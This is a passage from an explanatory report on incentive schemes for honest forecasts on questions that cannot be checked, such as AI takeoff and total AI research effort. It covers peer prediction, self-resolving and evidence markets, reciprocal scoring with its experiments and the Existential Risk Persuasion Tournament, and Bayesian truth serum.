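The same thing happens with takeoff if everyone starts out 80% sure that it will be fast. A forecaster whose research points to "slow" still thinks there is a 55% chance that a peer found "fast", so a bonus for agreeing would lead her to say "fast". Peer prediction instead treats her report as a prediction of what the peer will say. Reporting "slow" counts as predicting a 55% chance that the peer says "fast", and reporting "fast" counts as predicting a 66% chance. Because she believes the chance is 55%, her expected log score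 is higher if she reports honestly (−0.688) than if she lies (−0.713).

An organiser can also score each report against the average of everyone's, which is easier to explain. Lehmann describes an experiment on unlikely events in which this method improved accuracy over flat pay about as much as the Brier score did. In another study, people who earned more for being close to the median guess predicted Australian box office takings better than chance. They did much better on other questions where the researchers scored them against the true figures, though those questions may have been easier. A forecaster who thinks she knows something the crowd doesn't will still be tempted to move her report towards the crowd's.

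### How much research a prize can buy

Scaling up every payment by the same factor keeps honest reporting the best strategy and increases the reward for doing research. Suppose a forecaster in the even-odds example earns $300 more when her report matches her peer's than when it doesn't. She matches 58% of the time if she does the research and reports it honestly, and 50% of the time if she guesses. Research therefore raises her expected payment by 8% of $300, or $24. To cover $100 worth of work, the gap between the two payments would have to be $1,250.

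The same calculation shows how large a conflict of interest the scheme can withstand. A forecaster who lies about her finding matches 42% of the time, so lying costs her 16% of $300, or $48, on average. If she works for an AI company and would gain more than $48 by reporting a slow takeoff, she is better off lying.

These figures assume that research is right 70% of the time. If it is right only 55% of the time, which may be optimistic for a question like takeoff, two honest forecasters agree 50.5% of the time and the research is worth $1.50.

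### What the organiser has to know

The calculation needs a common prior, the starting belief that people are assumed to share before each gets private information. Forecasters of takeoff don't have one. Suppose the organiser assumes even odds, but one forecaster privately started out 80% sure of a fast takeoff and then found evidence for a slow one. She thinks her peer has a 55% chance of saying "fast". If she honestly reports "slow", the organiser will put that chance at 42%. If she falsely reports "fast", the organiser will put it at 58%, which is much closer to what she believes. She therefore expects a higher score from lying (−0.689) than from honesty (−0.723).

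Miller and colleagues suggest also asking people for their prior beliefs, preferably before they see any evidence. This works for a reviewer who has not yet opened a paper, but most people who would enter a contest about takeoff have been reading about it for years. Bayesian truth serum, a related scheme, asks forecasters what they expect others to say, so the organiser does not need to know the prior.

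The organiser also has to know how reliable each person's research is. A website's operators can estimate this from thousands of past ratings, but there is no record of past AI takeoffs to use. For niplav's estimate of AI research effort, the organiser would need to know how likely an entrant is to report 1.7 million researcher-years if the truth is 1 million, but an organiser who knew that would have little need for the contest.

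Each person's finding must help predict what her peer will report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which tries out AI-assisted methods for research in economic theory, describes a scheme that failed to meet this condition. One of the methods produced the scheme to make graders honest, but it scored each grader against a quantity that was by design unrelated to the grader's own finding. A grader who always gave the same mark would have scored at least as well as an honest one, and the method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme.

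Participants must care only about their average payment, since someone who dislikes risk may prefer a safer report. Miller and colleagues suggest paying in lottery tickets to avoid this problem. Participants must also trust the organiser, because few of them will check the mathematics, and an honest forecaster who loses money may blame her honesty.

### Everybody says "fast"

If every forecaster in the even-odds example says "fast" whatever she has found, each matches her peer and earns ln 0.58 = −0.545, which is more than the −0.680 she expects when everyone reports honestly. Nobody gains by being the only one to say "slow", since that earns ln 0.42 = −0.868. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable outcome in which everyone gives the same report whatever they know. Forecasters can reach it by agreeing in advance or by separately noticing that it pays more.

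According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), the two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice are equilibria like this and the requirement that the organiser know the prior.

People do find these equilibria. Lehmann describes the first laboratory test, which Gao and three co-authors published in 2014. Workers recruited online played many rounds of a simple version of the game, with two possible signals and four possible outcomes per round, and could see what each outcome would pay. They soon settled on untruthful reports that paid better than truthful ones. A control group on flat pay was more truthful. The experiment's design favoured flat pay, because honesty took no effort and players had many rounds in which to learn to coordinate. Strangers who enter a contest once would find it harder to coordinate,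 and doing research would take them more effort than reporting a signal took the players.

Miller and colleagues foresaw collusion and suggested choosing each forecaster's peer at random after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and calling in an outside expert if any appear. They also showed how to take each forecaster's payment out of another's, so that the total is always zero and the group as a whole can't gain by colluding. Forecasters would then earn nothing on average whether they all reported honestly or all said "fast", and saying "fast" takes no research.

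A better repair penalizes uniform answers. When there are two possible signals, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that a modified scheme can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. In the takeoff example, one way to do this is to deduct 0.5 from a forecaster's score whenever ten others all give the same answer. If everybody says "fast", each now earns −1.045. Ten honest forecasters rarely all agree, so honesty still earns about −0.694, and tossing a coin earns −0.707. The deduction depends only on what other people report, so it gives nobody a reason to change her own answer. A colluding group could avoid the deduction by paying two members to say "slow".

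### Comparing answers across many questions

If the organiser has many similar questions, they can use a simpler repair that doesn't require knowing the prior. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed it in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. The organiser pays two people a bonus if their answers to the same question match, and deducts the same amount if one person's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question. The second comparison measures how often they would agree without having learned anything about the particular question.

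Suppose the organiser has many questions like the takeoff one, each with even odds, and each forecaster's research is right 70% of the time. Two honest forecasters match 58% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time on different questions, so on average they earn the difference, 0.08 of the bonus. If both always say "fast", they match every time on the same question and on different questions, so they earn nothing.

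| What everybody does | Average score, one question | Average share of the bonus, many questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | −0.680 | 0.08 |
| Always says "fast" | −0.545 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | −0.706 | 0 |
| Reports the opposite of her finding | −0.680 | 0.08 |

The last row shows a remaining weakness. If everyone swaps the labels, they earn as much as they would by being honest, though they are unlikely to all do so without a signal to coordinate on.

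In 2016 Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two answers. Their scheme pays for pairs of answers that tend to occur together more often than they would by chance. It is "informed-truthful", which *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) defines to mean that honesty is an equilibrium, pays at least as much as any other way of behaving, and pays strictly more than giving answers that ignore what people know.

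These schemes don't work for a single question about takeoff. *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019) notes that they need at least two tasks, and the tasks have to resemble one another. If the organiser pairs the takeoff question with one about the number of AI researchers in 1980, the rate at which answers match across the two questions doesn't show how often two uninformed people would agree on takeoff.

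### Agreement through cheap cues

niplav's estimate could be split into similar questions. An organiser could ask, for each year since 1956, whether the number of AI researchers grew by more than 5%. But anyone who has heard of the AI winters can answer "no" for the winter years and "yes" for the others without looking anything up.

Repeating the familiar story pays much better than research. Suppose a fifth of the years were winters and the true answer was "no" in exactly those years. If forecasters study the records and are right 70% of the time, their answers match 58% of the time for the same year and 53% for different years, so they earn 5% of the bonus. If they follow the familiar story, their answers always match for the same year and match 68% of the time for different years, so they earn 32%. They would earn just as much if the story were wrong and the field had kept growing through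 the winters.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, showed that peer prediction, which pays people by comparing their reports, can't ensure honest reports when people can coordinate on easily observed features of the thing they are judging. For example, a student paid to mark other students' essays might grade them by length if she expects the other markers to do the same.

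They suggest a simpler method for cases where a trusted evaluator can check a few reports. With some probability the organiser pays a person for agreeing with the trusted evaluator, and otherwise pays a flat fee. They found that this gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction schemes, with fewer checks. For the yearly questions, a historian could count researchers for three or four years chosen at random after everyone has answered, but nobody can check answers about takeoff this way.

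### A market that ends without an answer

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, proposes a method for a single question that lets forecasters see one another's reports. The method scores them against the report of someone who has seen more than they had, rather than comparing two people who report separately.

The market takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether people have spent more than 1 million researcher-years on AI. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and reports a new probability. After every report, the market has a small fixed chance of ending, so nobody knows who will be last. The last trader's forecast then stands in for the answer.

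The last few traders receive a flat fee, and every other trader is scored on how much closer she moved the forecast to the final one. Suppose the market stands at 50%, a trader moves it to 60%, and the last trader says 70%. She earns 0.7 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = 0.061. If she had moved it to 40%, she would have lost 0.102. An organiser who wants an average of 20 scored traders and 5 on the flat fee would end the market with a probability of 1 in 25 after each report.

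Traders close to the end need a flat fee because they could otherwise influence the forecast that decides their pay. In the paper's example, a trader's private information puts the probability at 49%, but different information would have put it at 99%. The next trader knows very little and believes whatever the first one reports. If the next trader's forecast decides the first trader's score, honestly reporting 49% scores about −0.693 and falsely reporting 99% scores about −0.055, because agreeing on a confident forecast scores better than agreeing on an uncertain one. When enough independent traders come in between, their information outweighs the false report.

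The number of later traders needed to limit a trader's influence depends on how much each trader knows. In the paper's analysis, if everyone's information is right 70% of the time, the upper limit on a trader's influence shrinks by about 8% with each later trader, so eight later traders halve it. If the information is right only 55% of the time, halving it takes about 138 later traders.

The design also discourages traders from all repeating the same number, because anyone who leaves the forecast unchanged earns zero and only the first trader can profit. In a variant that scores each trader against someone a fixed, even number of places later, traders can alternate between 0% and 100% and in theory all earn infinite payments. Scoring everyone against the same last trader prevents this.

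The authors prove that honesty is an equilibrium if traders share a prior, their information is independent given the truth, and enough of them are informed. Unlike in the original peer prediction method, the organiser doesn't need to know the prior. For an estimate like niplav's, the organiser would have to run several markets, for totals above 500,000, 1 million, 2 million and so on, each with enough informed traders. The authors call empirical tests the most important next step.

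### Letting the evidence decide

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, object that a self-resolving market refers only to its own participants' beliefs. In their design, traders earn money for submitting evidence as well as forecasts, and the payment is largest when the market is most uncertain. Each piece of evidence supports or counts against each possible answer. Once the market has collected a set number of pieces, it closes and a random draw decides the outcome, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports.

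Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction to check whether the evidence is relevant and true, but rejected it because the people doing the checking could also be trading. A trader who has bet on a fast takeoff would approve only evidence for a fast takeoff. A trader who plans to bet later would want to reject all evidence, because each accepted piece reduces what later traders can earn. Peer-prediction schemes usually assume that people have no interest in the outcome beyond their payment, and overcoming a trader's interest could require very large payments.

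They give the job to an LLM judge instead. Anyone who thinks the judge is wrong can stake money to argue the case, and loses the stake if the judge doesn't change its verdict. They acknowledge that the judge is still a single point of failure. A dispute would have exposed the failing test in niplav's program only if a trader had run it.

Their random draw also involves a trade-off between limiting manipulation and following the evidence. Suppose a takeoff market closes after 100 pieces of evidence, 60 of which point to "fast", and one trader holds 10 of the pieces and could withhold some. To guarantee that this shifts the final odds by at most 5 percentage points, the organiser must make the draw so random that "fast" wins only 55% of the time. With a less random draw, "fast" would win 88% of the time, but the organiser would lose that guarantee. Traders are also betting on how the market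 will resolve, which may differ from what they believe about takeoff.

The paper's main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. Evidence about takeoff is harder to count because one strong piece can matter more than ten weak ones, as with Davidson's lower bounds for the compute gap.

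### Forecasters who use the same sources

All these schemes except the one based on occasional checks rely on people getting their information separately. Two forecasters who read the same METR report may agree because they both relied on it, including any errors in it, just as the versions of the AI Futures Project's model agreed because they shared assumptions.

Language models make the problem worse, because a forecaster can now ask a model for an answer and get the same one as everybody else. Using models from different developers helps only partly, since the models share some biases.

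Suppose ten forecasters all ask the same model about takeoff, the model is right 70% of the time, and all ten report its answer, "fast". An organiser who thinks they worked independently will calculate odds of almost 5,000 to 1 in favour of a fast takeoff. The true odds are 7 to 3, because all ten reports came from one source. The forecasters have all reported honestly, and each earns −0.545, the best average score available.

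The person who did her own research does worse. Suppose her research is right 80% of the time, more often than the model, and points to "slow", but she knows that the model said "fast". Even if only one in ten of her peers copies the model, she has a slightly better than even chance of being compared with a peer who says "fast", and a false "fast" pays more than the truth. If she reports "fast", the organiser loses the new information from her research.

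A self-resolving market handles part of this well. The organiser can ask the model first and open the market at its forecast, so a trader who just repeats it earns nothing. But if traders then ask the same model and treat its answer as new evidence, each will push the forecast further in the same direction. The last trader's forecast will be too extreme, and the market will pay the traders who pushed it that way.

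The organiser of an ordinary peer-prediction scheme can also publish the model's answer before anyone reports, and use it as the common prior. In the example, everyone would start from a 70% belief in "fast". A forecaster who found "slow" would again do best by reporting it, as long as her peers reported what they had found. If they all reported the model's answer instead, she would do best to report it too.

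Asking for reasons is another way to separate shared information from new information. Hossain and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Srinivasan, Karger, Bakker and Chen on paying people for explanations instead of probabilities. If ten forecasters all said "fast" because of METR's report, their explanations would show that they shared one reason. For niplav's question, an organiser could ask every entrant where they got the growth rate after 2012, and count those who got it from the same model as one entrant.

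## Do forecasters who predict each other get closer to the truth?

Most peer-prediction schemes compare a forecaster with a peer chosen at random, who may know little or repeat a language model's answer. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a better target. The organiser recruits people who have done well on questions that resolved, divides them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person for being close to the other group's median forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method for questions about the effects of policies and about the distant future.

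### Aiming at the other group's median

Suppose an organiser uses the method on niplav's question, and the five members of group B put total AI research effort at 400,000, 1 million, 2 million, 3 million and 60 million researcher-years. Their median is 2 million. A member of group A who said 1 million is off by a factor of 2, and one who said 10 million is off by a factor of 5. If the penalty is the squared distance on a logarithmic scale, the second person loses about five times as much as the first. Karger and colleagues use the median so that a few extreme forecasts don't determine everyone's pay. The mean here would be about 13 million because of the one forecast of 60 million.

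Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why forecasters who predict each other might get closer to the truth. If they all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on, though they could converge on a different one.

Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't see one another's answers, and they win a prize only if all three match. If they all say 0, none of them gains by changing their answer alone, so this is an uninformative equilibrium, like the one in which everybody says "fast". It is also an equilibrium if they all say 100 million or all say 500 million.

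The lazy answers stop being equilibria if Anna always does the modelling, Bob and Charlie know that somebody does, and everyone who does it reaches the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling too. They don't need to know that it's Anna who always does it, and the argument still holds with a million forecasters.

However, it relies on a prize that pays only when everybody matches, so Anna alone can stop everyone from winning. The prize that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice pays for closeness to a median. If 49 of the 50 people in each group say 100 million after a quick search, the median is 100 million whatever Anna says, and nobody earns more by working harder. Careful people may also reach different numbers, as happened in the six analyses of COVID-19's origin.

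### Four reasons to report something else

Karger and colleagues expected that some forecasters would be tempted to depart from honest reporting, and they suggested remedies for four kinds of temptation.

A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased may adjust her answer to match that bias. The remedy is to recruit people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. In their 2022 plan for a larger tournament, Karger and colleagues add that the method fails if forecasters can guess the other group's views from its reputation, for example by assuming that China hawks will exaggerate the risk of war.

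She may also know something that the other group doesn't, such as the contents of an article in a language few people read. The remedy is to use large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if each person has only a 1% chance, the chance that they all miss it is about 61%. Anyone who finds the article also has to persuade enough colleagues to move the median.

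Forecasters may be lazy, so organisers can choose people who value their reputations, require visible contributions to group discussions, and give prizes for the best written reasoning. Two friends in different groups may also agree on their answers in advance. To guard against this, organisers can keep membership anonymous, watch the discussions for signs of collusion, or use more than two groups.

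### The pull towards what everybody already believes

Private information causes a deeper problem when forecasters share a starting belief. Suppose everyone begins by thinking that people have spent about 1 million researcher-years on AI, and one forecaster's own research points to 10 million. If she gives the two figures equal weight, her honest estimate is their midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3.2 million (10^6.5).

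She then has to predict the other group. She thinks the truth is 3.2 million, so she expects its members' evidence to centre there. But they also started from 1 million and will move only halfway towards their evidence, so she expects their honest reports to centre on about 1.8 million. If she wants only to match them, she will report 1.8 million. If they reason the same way about her, she should report 1.3 million, and each further round of this reasoning lowers her report, to 1.2 million and eventually to 1 million.

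Most people care about the truth as well as the prize. The table shows what a forecaster reports if all forecasters have the same mix of motives, their evidence is independent and equally good, and the penalties are squared distances on the logarithmic scale.

| How much she cares about agreement | Her report (researcher-years) |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.2 million |
| As much as about the truth | 2.2 million |
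| Nine times as much as about the truth | 1.2 million |
| She cares only about agreement | 1 million |

In the last case, everybody in both groups would report 1 million even if they had all found evidence for 10 million. The organiser would see two separate groups agree exactly on a number that all their research contradicts.

Better research weakens the pull toward 1 million for any forecaster who cares about the truth at all. If the forecaster gives her evidence 90% of the weight, her honest estimate is 7.9 million, and she reports 6.6 million if she cares equally about truth and agreement. A forecaster who cares only about agreement still reports 1 million.

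The original peer-prediction scheme corrects for a shared starting belief if the organiser knows what that belief is. Reciprocal scoring does not. Lehmann classifies it as an agreement bonus applied to groups.

*Reciprocal Scoring* avoids the pull in its model by assuming that forecasters consider every value equally likely before doing any research. A forecaster whose research points to 10 million then believes 10 million, expects the other group's evidence to centre there, and reports it. Forecasters must also care about the truth at least a little, because if they cared only about agreement, they could all report half the value their research pointed to and nobody would gain by changing.

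In this model, a prize for agreement also encourages research. Suppose *e* units of effort give a forecaster evidence with a variance of 1/*e*, she cares about truth with strength *a*, and the prize for agreement has strength *p*. Her evidence is her best guess at both the truth and the average forecast, so her expected loss from inaccuracy is (*a* + *p*)/*e*. If each unit of effort adds *c* to her loss, she does best by choosing *e* = √((*a* + *p*)/*c*). Raising the prize until *a* + *p* is four times as large therefore doubles her effort and halves the variance of her evidence. But if forecasters do share a starting belief and care only about agreement, they will all report 1 million whatever they find, so no prize for agreement will induce them to do research.

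Forecasters of AI research effort have starting beliefs, and those who have read niplav's post probably start near 1.7 million. An organiser who uses reciprocal scoring should therefore avoid publishing an estimate beforehand, although publishing one can help in ordinary peer prediction.

### An experiment with questions that resolved

Karger and colleagues tested whether the method reduces accuracy by using questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed comprehension checks or gave impossible answers. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, they gave a median and four other percentiles, ranging from the 5th to the 95th.

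The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. In the Brier group, the five people whose forecasts were closest to the outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal group, the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had ranked in the top 2% in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the control group, the researchers drew five winners at random.

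The study measured each person's error on a scale where 0 is the control group's average and lower is better. The median error was −0.52 in the reciprocal group, −0.53 in the Brier group and −0.34 in the control group. The reciprocal group spent about 44 minutes, the Brier group 41 and the control group 37. The superforecasters did much better, at −0.87, but typically took more than two hours. Choosing good forecasters was associated with a further gain almost twice as large as the gain associated with offering the prize.

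The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group on a measure that used all five points of the distribution, where lower scores are better. It scored −0.51, the Brier group −0.61 and the control group −0.32. This measure adds up the squared distances between each point and the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges. In the paper's example, a forecaster who gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for a day that turns out at 75 gets a total of 1,125. A forecaster who entered 80 five times, expressing no uncertainty, would get 125. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider than the Brier group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so part of its worse score may come from expressing more uncertainty.

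Lehmann points out that this experiment was closer to scoring people against a good proxy for the truth than to reciprocal scoring itself. The superforecasters were competing for the best Brier scores, so they had a strong incentive to predict the real outcome. On a question that never resolves, the other group has no outcome to predict and is itself trying to guess what people will say.

The participants also seem to have largely ignored the difference between the two tasks. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was, even though only the reciprocal group stood to gain by matching them. The differences were mostly small. Most likely, both groups simply tried to answer the questions, which is what the method's designers want. But that means we can learn little from the experiment about what people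 do when they have a good idea of how the other group's view differs from their own.

### Two teams on COVID-19 policies

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records to forecast questions whose answers can't be checked. They asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under current policies, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies, or either of two combinations of them. The difference between the two forecasts is the estimated effect of the policy.

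The word "immediately" prevents a common mistake. Suppose there is an even chance that the pandemic will be mild, with 200,000 deaths, or severe, with 400,000. A mask mandate would cut deaths by 10%, but governments adopt one 20% of the time in a mild pandemic and 80% of the time in a severe one. A forecaster should expect 324,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 240,000 if there isn't, because a mandate is a sign of a severe pandemic. Somebody who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that mandates cause 84,000 extra deaths. An organiser who asked how fast an AI company will progress if it stops using AI in its research would face the same problem, since the companies that stop may differ from the ones that don't.

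The teams worked for two weeks and saw nobody else's forecasts for the first four days. The organisers paid each person according to how close her forecasts were to the other team's medians. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, about 48,000, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save none that year.

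Some later studies of real policies supported the ranking, for instance by finding that bans on large gatherings did relatively little. Others found weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, though the teams had ranked them as the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most that American governments imposed, so the comparison is rough.

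The forecast of deaths under current policies can be checked, and it was much too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 285,000 deaths, and the reported total was almost 379,000. For 2021 their median was 110,000, and the total had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September, already above their 95th percentile of 300,000. This doesn't show that their estimates of the policies' effects were wrong. But the two teams drew on the same published models and news, so their agreement doesn't rule out an error that both took from those sources.

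In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their true belief by about 15% on average. Four forecasters cited the other team's likely bias as a reason, and three cited private information. The most common reason, cited by seven people, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's median, even if it was inaccurate. The forecasting platform showed forecasters their own team's median, which gave each team a shared figure to move towards.

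### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest use of the method was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, some with deadlines as late as 2100. They worked first alone and then in teams, which wrote up the best arguments for the team's median forecast and for higher and lower ones.

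In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues called the use of reciprocal scoring "shadowing". Alongside each question about the distant future, forecasters would predict others' answers and learn within days how well they had done. Karger and colleagues also proposed rewarding explanations that moved readers' forecasts in the right direction. If a reader raises her forecast from 50% to 70% after reading an explanation and the event happens, her Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so the explanation's author earns 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the penalty rises to 0.49 and the author loses 0.24. The reward depends on the answer, so it can only work directly on questions that resolve.

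In the tournament, participants gave their own forecast and, separately, predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Someone who thought the risk was 10% but expected the others to say 1% could report both figures without moving her own forecast towards theirs. But paying her to predict others gave her no direct reason to work on her own forecast. The organisers were relying on her to learn about the risk while she studied other people's opinions of it.

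According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

The people who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of every risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best gave extinction a 0.4% chance, while the worst fifth gave it 7%. Among experts, the best fifth said 1.1% and the worst fifth said 32%.

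### Why did better predictors see less risk?

*The Returns to Science* suggests that people who can say what others think have probably understood the others' arguments. If so, their own estimates take more of the arguments into account and deserve more weight. The organisers hoped this was true when they designed the tournament.

Some participants may have had little chance to understand the arguments, though. One who commented on the announcement said that feedback often took more than a week, that other people's notes were hard to follow, and that it was hard to feel any connection with a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The 2021 paper lists anonymity among its remedies against cheating, but anonymity may also have discouraged the discussion that was supposed to spread information.

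The published version of the tournament paper, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), supports a different explanation. It found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. People often assume that others agree with them more than they do, and someone with an unusual view who makes this mistake will predict others' forecasts badly. The experts may have been especially prone to it, since many of them had ties to effective altruism, where concern about AI is common.

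The fifth of experts who predicted best gave 1.1%, well below the expert median of 6%, so this can't be the whole explanation. If it were, people with views close to the median would have predicted best. One reason for the gap may be that the experts also had to predict the superforecasters, whose median was 1%.

Another possible reason is the arithmetic of scoring. Suppose the others' median is 1%, one forecaster believes 0.1% and another believes 10%. Each predicts a median halfway between her own estimate and the actual median on a logarithmic scale, so they predict 0.32% and 3.2%. Both are wrong by a factor of 3.2, but the low forecaster misses by about 0.7 percentage points and the high forecaster by about 2.2. If the score uses squared distances in percentage points, the high forecaster's penalty is ten times as large, although she understands the others just as well. A score based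 on ratios would treat the two equally.

Skill at predicting others could still be a sign of general forecasting skill. The best check would be to compare it with accuracy on the tournament's questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* made a related comparison and found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Good predictors of others may still be right about extinction, but this finding removes one reason for believing that they are.

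The finding is therefore good evidence that people with high estimates misjudged what others thought, but weak evidence about the risk itself. If an organiser gave more weight to forecasters who predicted others well, the extra weight would tend to go to people close to the consensus, and the consensus would look better supported than it was.

Publishing the results also makes the experiment hard to repeat. Anyone can now look up what superforecasters said in 2022, so a participant could predict a new panel's forecasts fairly well without reading any arguments.

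### Predicting schools of thought and other judges

The 2021 paper describes a variant from Scoblic and colleagues, who identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. The organiser does not need an unbiased panel, because everyone knows roughly where each school stands. For takeoff, an organiser could ask entrants to predict the median forecast of each of two groups, economists who expect a shortage of computing power to slow AI progress and forecasters who expect a fast takeoff. An entrant who gets both right has shown that she understands the disagreement, but she may not know which group is right.

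Karger and colleagues also want teams to predict one another's opinions about which questions are worth asking, which explanations are convincing and which policies would help most. A contest organiser could pay judges this way. Two panels would score niplav's program separately, and each judge would earn more the closer her score came to the other panel's median.

Suppose one judge runs the program and finds the test that fails. She thinks the program deserves a 5 for robustness, but she expects judges who don't notice the failure to give it a 7. The other panel has three judges, so at least two of them must notice the failure to move the median. If each has a 20% chance of noticing, the chance that at least two do is about 10%, so she does best to report 7. The organiser can avoid this by letting judges on both panels post errors that anyone can verify, such as a failing test, before they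 score, while keeping their opinions of the program private until everyone has reported.

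## What does Bayesian truth serum reward, and has it worked?

A judge who earns more for matching a median has a reason to hide an unusual opinion. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in *Science* in 2004, can reward that opinion if more judges hold it than the group predicted. Each judge picks one of a fixed set of answers and predicts what share of the judges will pick each one. The theory assumes that the judges share a common prior, but the organiser doesn't need to know it.

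### An answer and a prediction

A person's score has two parts:

- information score = ln(*x* ÷ *y*), for the answer she gave
- prediction score = the sum, over all the answers, of *x* × ln(*p* ÷ *x*)

Here *x* is the share of respondents who gave an answer, *y* is the group's average prediction of *x*, and *p* is her own prediction of *x*. The average is a geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the predictions.

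Suppose an organiser asks whether people had spent more than 1 million researcher-years on AI by 2025, and 40% of respondents say yes. On average, all respondents predicted that 25% would. Everyone who said yes gets an information score of ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47, and everyone who said no gets ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. Someone who predicted 30% yes also gets a prediction score of 0.4 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.4) + 0.6 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.6), or about −0.02. A prediction of 10% would have scored −0.31, and one of exactly 40% would have scored 0, the maximum.

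If both parts count equally, the group's scores always add up to zero. The organiser can therefore add each person's score, positive or negative, to a fixed fee without changing the total cost. Here the serum moves money from the people who said no to those who said yes.

If everybody says yes and predicts that everybody will, they all score zero. An honest group also averages zero, so this uninformative equilibrium scores as well as honesty and takes no research. In the original peer-prediction scheme, it scored better than honesty. The organiser can break the tie in favour of honesty by giving the prediction score half weight. If everyone in the example had predicted 25%, the honest group would then average about 0.03 each, which is a small reward for doing the research.

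### Why her own opinion looks more common to her

People tend to think an opinion is more common if they hold it themselves. That is reasonable, because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others have found.

Suppose everyone knows beforehand that the evidence will lead either 40% or 10% of respondents to yes, and thinks the two cases equally likely. A respondent whose own evidence points to yes now considers the 40% case four times as likely as the 10% case, so she predicts that 34% will say yes. A respondent whose evidence points to no predicts 22%. Since most people will have found no, the first respondent expects the group's average prediction to be below her own 34%. She therefore expects yes to be more common than the group predicts. By the same reasoning, the second respondent expects no to be more common than the group predicts. In a large group, their expected information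 scores are:

| What the respondent found | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for yes | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Evidence for no | −0.33 | 0.02 |

An honest answer scores higher than a false one in both rows, but not when the respondent knows that her knowledge is unusual. Imagine a historian who has found payroll records that nobody else has seen, and is sure that the answer is yes. She expects only 5% of respondents to say yes, and expects the group to predict 25%. She would then expect to score ln(0.05 ÷ 0.25) = −1.61 for an honest yes and 0.24 for a false no. The theory rules this case out by assuming that everyone draws the same conclusions from the same evidence, but the organiser would most like to hear from respondents like her.

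### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

An organiser can use the same two questions to choose an answer as well as to pay people. The "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more support than people predicted. In the example, it selects yes, although 60% of respondents said no.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and historic city, and they expect almost everyone to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also expect most people to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual share of "yes" answers, so the rule selects "no".

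Prelec and his co-authors tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most of the predicted votes were close to an even split, so the rule had little room to improve on the majority. On the 290 questions where respondents also stated their confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

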